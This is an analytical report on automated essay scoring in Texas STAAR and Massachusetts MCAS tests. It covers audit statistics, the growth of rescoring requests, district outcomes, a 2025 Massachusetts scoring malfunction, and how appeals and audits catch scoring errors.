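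A new version is easier to justify between sessions than during one, but the operator still needs to protect the comparison with earlier years. The operator can have both versions score the same few hundred answers from each year and compare their scores with blind human marks. If the new version is more generous because the old one was too harsh, the change is a correction, and anyone comparing results across the two years needs to know its size. If the new version is more generous but the old one already matched the human marks, the operator should fix the new version before using it to score anyone.

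## Learning from appeals and failures in state testing

A frozen model keeps its faults until somebody notices them, and it may be a teacher who does so by comparing a student's essay with its score. Texas and Massachusetts use engines to score essays in their state tests, and both have changed scores after schools questioned them.

### How Texas scores written answers

The State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) include reading tests for grades 3 to 8 and for two high school English courses. Each test has an essay and two shorter written answers. An automated engine has scored most of these responses since December 2023. Region 13 Education Service Center's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts* describes how the state first tried the engine on spring 2023 answers that people had already scored.

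The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes how developers train and test the scoring engine for each question on human-scored answers from field tests. The agency requires the engine to agree with people as often as people agree with each other. During live scoring, the engine scores every answer in English, and people also score at least a quarter of them. Some of these come from a random sample, while others received a low-confidence machine score or have something unusual about them, such as words absent from the training answers. The human score then replaces the machine score. People score all answers on the Spanish version.

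State officials correctly stress that the engine doesn't learn from one answer to the next, but it is retrained partway through scoring. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* explains that Cambium Assessment, which supplies the engine, retrained it for every question a few days after testing closed, using human scores from the random sample. The new version then rescored every answer, so all students' final machine scores came from the same version.

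The retraining data consisted mainly of answers on which two readers had agreed, so they included too few difficult cases. For the tenth-grade essay, Cambium had only 2,515 usable essays, 6% of the random sample. Cambium wants human scores to come back faster in future.

### What the 2024 scoring study found

The spring 2024 reading tests produced 9.69 million written answers, and people supplied the final score for 28.2% of them:

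| Reason for human scoring | Short answers | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| Low confidence | 16.3% | 16.5% |
| Something unusual | 1.6% | 3.7% |

The agency had set the confidence threshold so that about 10% of answers would go to people. The actual share was higher because either version of the engine could flag an answer, and the two versions often flagged different ones.

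The human scorers didn't see the machine scores, so the random sample worked as a blind audit. Averaged across the questions, the results were:

| Type of score | Two people agree exactly | Engine matches final human score | QWK, engine and human | Engine matches on low-confidence answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers, 0–1 | 94% | 96% | 0.91 | 85% |
| Short answers, 0–2 | 76% | 79% | 0.80 | 60% |
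| Essay conventions, 0–4 | – | 58% | 0.84 | 38% |
| Essay ideas, 0–6 | – | 54% | 0.88 | 38% |

On short answers, the engine matched the final human score slightly more often than two people matched each other. Some of that advantage may arise because an expert had settled some of the final scores, and settled scores are less erratic than a single reader's. Essays have no equivalent figure for two people, because the final human score is normally the sum of two readers' scores. The engine differed from that sum by at least two points on about 9% of conventions scores and 10% of ideas scores.

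Low-confidence routing did find answers that were hard to score, as people also disagreed more about them. Two human scorers matched on 79% of the short ones, compared with 85% in the random sample. The study gives no separate agreement figure for answers whose machine score was accepted. If about a fifth of the answers eligible for this check had low confidence, the engine must have matched people on roughly 90% of the accepted short answers but only about 58% of the accepted ideas scores.

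Before drawing the random sample for the audit, the software gave an automatic zero to about 10% of essays, or roughly 320,000, and left them out of the sample. It did this mostly because they had fewer than nine words or because at least 80% of the text matched the passage or the question. Most of those zeros are probably right, but if the software wrongly classed an essay as copied, only someone outside the scoring process would be likely to notice.

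The study also compared results for boys and girls, for Black, Latino and White students, and for students from poor families and those still learning English. It did not look separately at students with disabilities. The engine met the agency's criteria for every group on all but one question, a tenth-grade short answer on which it fell slightly short for boys and for students learning English. Average machine and human scores were within 0.05 standard deviations of each other for every group on each type of answer.

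Texas AFT, a teachers' union, worries that an engine trained on biased scores will repeat the bias, and that teachers will drill students in formulaic writing to suit the engine. The group results are reassuring about any bias the engine adds to human scoring, but not about bias already in the human scores, and they don't show how teachers respond.

Cambium, which was evaluating its own engine, concluded that the system was "accurate, reliable, and fair". The published tables are detailed enough for others to check much of the reasoning. The agency doesn't appear to have published the same analysis for 2025 or 2026, when nearly all the rescoring requests came in.

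### Three years of rescoring requests

A district that doubts a score can ask for a person to rescore the written answers, and parents can ask their district to request this. The Texas Education Agency's *Reporting Events* sets a $50 fee if the score doesn't improve. The score can't go down, according to the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025).

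Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, obtained the latest statewide figures for reading tests. The table combines them with the earlier newspaper's partial count for 2025:

| Spring | Requests | Scores raised | Share raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 | – | – |
| 2025 | 21,620 | nearly 6,200 by late July | about 28% |
| 2026 | 64,489 | more than 13,300 | about 21% |

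The 2024 figure is hard to reconcile with the more than 4,600 answers that the Dallas district alone reported submitting for review that year. One count may be of tests and the other of answers, or Dallas may have included other subjects.

The rise in requests may have causes other than worse scoring. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, told Menchaca that superintendents had heard about rescoring from one another and from the media. Doubtful scores also became easier to find. The Texas Education Agency (2025) announced in its programme updates for the year that districts could download written answers for a whole campus or district from spring 2026.

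Since December 2025, the Texas Education Agency has also had people rescore a student's essay, without a request, when the student's total is within one point of the next performance level. A new state law requires this rescoring from 2027–28, but Texas chose to start early, according to the agency's bulletin *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level* (2026). Region 4 Education Service Center's *February 2026 Accountability Updates* (2026) lists automatic rescoring among the features of the test that will replace STAAR in 2027–28.

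Automatic rescoring is free, and it changed which tests districts submitted. The full version of Menchaca's report, carried by the San Antonio broadcaster KSAT, quotes officials who used the savings to submit more students' tests. One district went on to submit tests from students who were two points short. The success rate could therefore have fallen from 28% to 21% because districts submitted different tests, so the fall is not evidence that the original scores had become more accurate.

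### What a raised score can show

About 21% of the requests in 2026 led to a higher score. That can't be used as an error rate for all 3.2 million reading tests, because districts chose which ones to submit. Their methods and results varied widely:

| District | Year | Tests submitted | Scores raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2025 | 5,420 | 35% |
| Dallas | 2026 | more than 5,100 | 34% |
| Alpine | 2025 | 79 | 37% |
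| Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City, grades 3–8 | 2026 | 452 | 29% |
| Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City, high school English | 2026 | 145 | 8% |
| Somerset | 2026 | 4 | 75% |

KSAT got the Schertz-Cibolo-Universal City and Somerset figures by asking local districts about their requests. Northside also responded. It had used its own modelling to pick a campus and submitted 60 tests from there. Three of the students reached a higher performance level.

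Nearly 90% of the districts and charter networks that asked for rescores had at least one score go up. That share can be high even if most rescored tests don't go up, because a district that submitted just ten tests, each with a 21% chance of a rise, would have a 91% chance of seeing at least one.

The 21% success rate may reflect only ordinary disagreement between scorers. On the 2024 figures, a fresh human reading would change the ideas score on about 42% of accepted essays. If half of those changes were upwards, 21% of the scores would rise even if nobody had picked out doubtful ones. The comparison is rough, because the 2026 requests also covered short answers and tests that people had scored first. Appeals can also succeed often without machine scoring. In Estonia, where two people mark each school-leaving essay, appeals raised more than half of the disputed scores.

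Texas never lowers a score on rescoring, so its results record only the disagreements that raise scores. Suppose people reread 100 essays from one district and would raise 21 scores and lower 21. Texas raises only the first 21, so the district's average rises even though the original scores were right on average. The rule benefits students, and some would be deterred from appealing if their scores could fall. But it favours districts that submit many tests for rescoring over those that submit few, and Texas grades all districts on the same A–F scale.

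A Texas court considered this evidence in July 2025, when it ruled against districts that had sued the state over STAAR. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring shows whether the engine and a person agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'". The districts had also pointed to a large number of zeros on essays. Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who advises Texas on its tests, testified for the state that the cause was a real decline in achievement, not the scoring system.

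Brister's point is sound when two scores are a point apart, but less convincing for the third-grade tests of 2025, as the Longview News-Journal describes them. Dallas submitted about 450 of these, and 85% received higher scores. In nearly 40% of cases, the score rose by at least four points out of ten. Statewide, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted. In the 2024 study, by contrast, the engine and the human scorers differed by two or more points on only 7% of third-grade ideas scores.

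Even if Dallas was very good at picking out its worst scores, the hand-picked set shows that large errors existed, though not how common they were or whether the engine or people made them. The Dallas superintendent, Stephanie Elizalde, asked, "What happened in third grade?" In a written reply to another superintendent, Michelle Rinehart of Alpine, the agency attributed changed scores in general to the scoring scale and the variability of judging writing. It added that districts tend to submit tests with a reasonable chance of a change. Both points are fair, but neither explains why third grade was so different.

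An operator could have people blindly rescore a random sample of third-grade essays that nobody had submitted for rescoring. If those scores also rose far more often than they fell, the fault would affect the whole grade. The 2026 results gave another reason to check third-grade scoring. ATPE's *TEA releases STAAR results for grades 3-8*, from an association of Texas educators, reports that no third-grader got full marks on the essay. In the 2024 sample, both the engine and the human scorers had given about 2% of third-graders full marks for ideas. A harder question or a stricter rubric could explain the change just as well as faulty scoring.

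### Who scored the test first

Of the scores that Texas raised in 2026, 58% had first come from the engine and 42% from people. This doesn't mean that the engine made more mistakes. It also scores far more answers, about 72% of them in 2024. To compare the two, one would need to know how many of the submitted tests each had scored. The figures would fit any of these cases:

| Submitted tests first scored by the engine | Engine's scores raised | Human scores raised |
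|---|---|---|
| 72% | 17% | 31% |
| 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 50% | 24% | 17% |

Even with the right row, the comparison would be unfair to the human scorers, because routing gives them the hardest answers. Many tests also mix engine-scored and human-scored answers, and the published split doesn't show how the state classified those tests.

Given the 42%, districts would still find plenty of scores that a second person would raise even if Texas dropped the engine and had people score everything. Rachel White, an education professor at the University of Texas at Austin, sees the tripling of requests as a sign of "a bit of a trust problem", whoever did the scoring.

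### The Massachusetts fault

In Massachusetts, a teacher's complaint uncovered a clear malfunction in the engine that scores essays on the state's MCAS tests. In July 2025, the teacher, who worked at the Reilly Elementary School in Lowell, noticed that some students' scores didn't match their essays. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, reread three of the essays. In *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, published by Boston.com, she recalls that one score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received a zero out of seven, and she gave it a six.

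Lowell told the state education department about the problem, and the department's contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays rescored. About 1,400 of 750,000 essays were affected, across 145 districts. That is an average of nearly ten essays per affected district, though the department described it as an average of one or two students.

The department described the cause only as a "temporary technical issue" that it had resolved by early August. It didn't explain what had failed or why its own checks missed it. State officials presented the year's results at the September meeting of the Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education. The board's minutes of that meeting, *Minutes of the Regular Meeting* (2025), don't mention the fault.

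People give a second score to 10% of the essays. If that sample was random, its roughly 75,000 essays should have included about 140 of those with faulty scores. That is too few to change overall agreement much, but a list of the largest gaps between human and machine scores should have exposed errors like the zero that became a six. The fault may also have arisen after the comparison, for instance when the software passed scores from one system to another, in which case a larger human sample wouldn't have helped.

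The state's earlier research couldn't have predicted such a fault because it tested how well the engine scored under normal conditions. In the Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Update on Automated Test Scoring* (2019), the commissioner of education reported that the engine met or exceeded nearly all the criteria in a trial on nearly 400,000 answers. An operator also has to check that the engine received the whole essay and that the scores reaching students are the ones the engine gave.

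Crocker-Roberge thinks automated scoring can get useful results to schools sooner, but doubts that a 10% human check is enough for high-stakes reporting. In *An open letter about AI grading children's essays*, Kang, a Massachusetts parent, wants people to score every essay and argues that the state has found only the obvious errors. Cognia did recheck the distribution of scores in randomly selected batches. That should reveal another large cluster of wrong zeros, but probably not scattered errors of a point or two.

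### What appeals catch and whom they leave out

Teachers are good at finding large, isolated scoring errors because they have read a student's work all year, and no audit uses that knowledge. In a table of scores, all zeros look the same, but a teacher will question a zero given to a strong essay. Teachers are much less likely to question a score that is slightly too low, and few people appeal a score that is too high.

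How an operator follows up on a complaint matters as much as the complaint itself. Massachusetts followed up on three essays from one school and found about 1,400 others, most of them in districts that may never have noticed a problem. In Texas, by contrast, a rescore changes only the test that the district submitted. An operator should group appeals by question and score, look for clusters such as the third-grade essays, and then look for similar cases among students who didn't appeal.

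In Texas, more than 250 of about 1,200 districts and charter networks asked for rescores in 2026. Some of the others, such as North East in San Antonio, looked and found nothing worth submitting. But a district needs staff with time to read essays, and it has to provide a purchase order before the state will process a request. Small districts can manage this, as Alpine did with only about 900 students, but they depend more on one determined superintendent.

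If the state charged its fee for every unsuccessful rescoring request in 2026, districts owed about $2.6 million, or $192 for each score raised. Ben Jones, the principal of Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, where most students come from low-income families, doubts that parents would risk $50 to have a test rescored. In 2025 the district took that risk for them by submitting 59 of the school's tests, and 22 scores went up. Seven students moved from failing English to passing, which spared some of them a remedial class.

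Districts also have a reason to request the rescores most likely to raise their A–F ratings, which depend partly on STAAR results. Low ratings can lead to school closures or a state takeover, according to Texas Public Radio's *STAAR scores are out. Houston ISD posts strongest gains in Algebra I* (2026). Dallas estimated that automatic and requested rescores together raised the ratings of five campuses in 2026. A district that selects tests for their effect on ratings will pass over a student whose score is badly wrong if correcting it wouldn't change the student's performance level.

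With automatic rescoring, nobody has to pay a fee or request a review, but it covers only students just below a cut-off and can miss the largest errors. Suppose a student deserves 33 points and the next level starts at 30. If the engine scores the essay four points too low, the student gets 29 and the state rescores it, but if the error is six points, the student gets 27 and nobody looks at the essay unless the school asks. Because automatic rescoring checks only scores just below a cut-off, it also misses most students who reached a level only because their essay was scored too high.

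Jake Kobersky, a spokesperson for the Texas Education Agency, told Menchaca that having people score everything would require four to five times as many human scorers, cost another $15 million to $20 million a year and delay results. The extra cost is about $5 to $6 for each of the 3.2 million reading tests, roughly a tenth of the rescoring fee. Texas may reasonably decide that the money is better spent elsewhere, particularly since people's scores also change on a second reading. But a few thousand extra blind readings in the grades where appeals succeed unusually often would cost very little by comparison.

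A separate correction in September 2026 reached more students than the requests did. Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* reports that about 27,200 students got extra credit for words, phrases or numbers they had typed. The engine hadn't scored any of these answers, so the correction doesn't show how accurate the engine is. In an annual review, content experts looked for answers that deserved credit but didn't fit the original scoring rules, such as "ferst" for "first". The agency applied their decisions to more than 1.6 million tests and updated the ratings of the affected schools without requiring an appeal.
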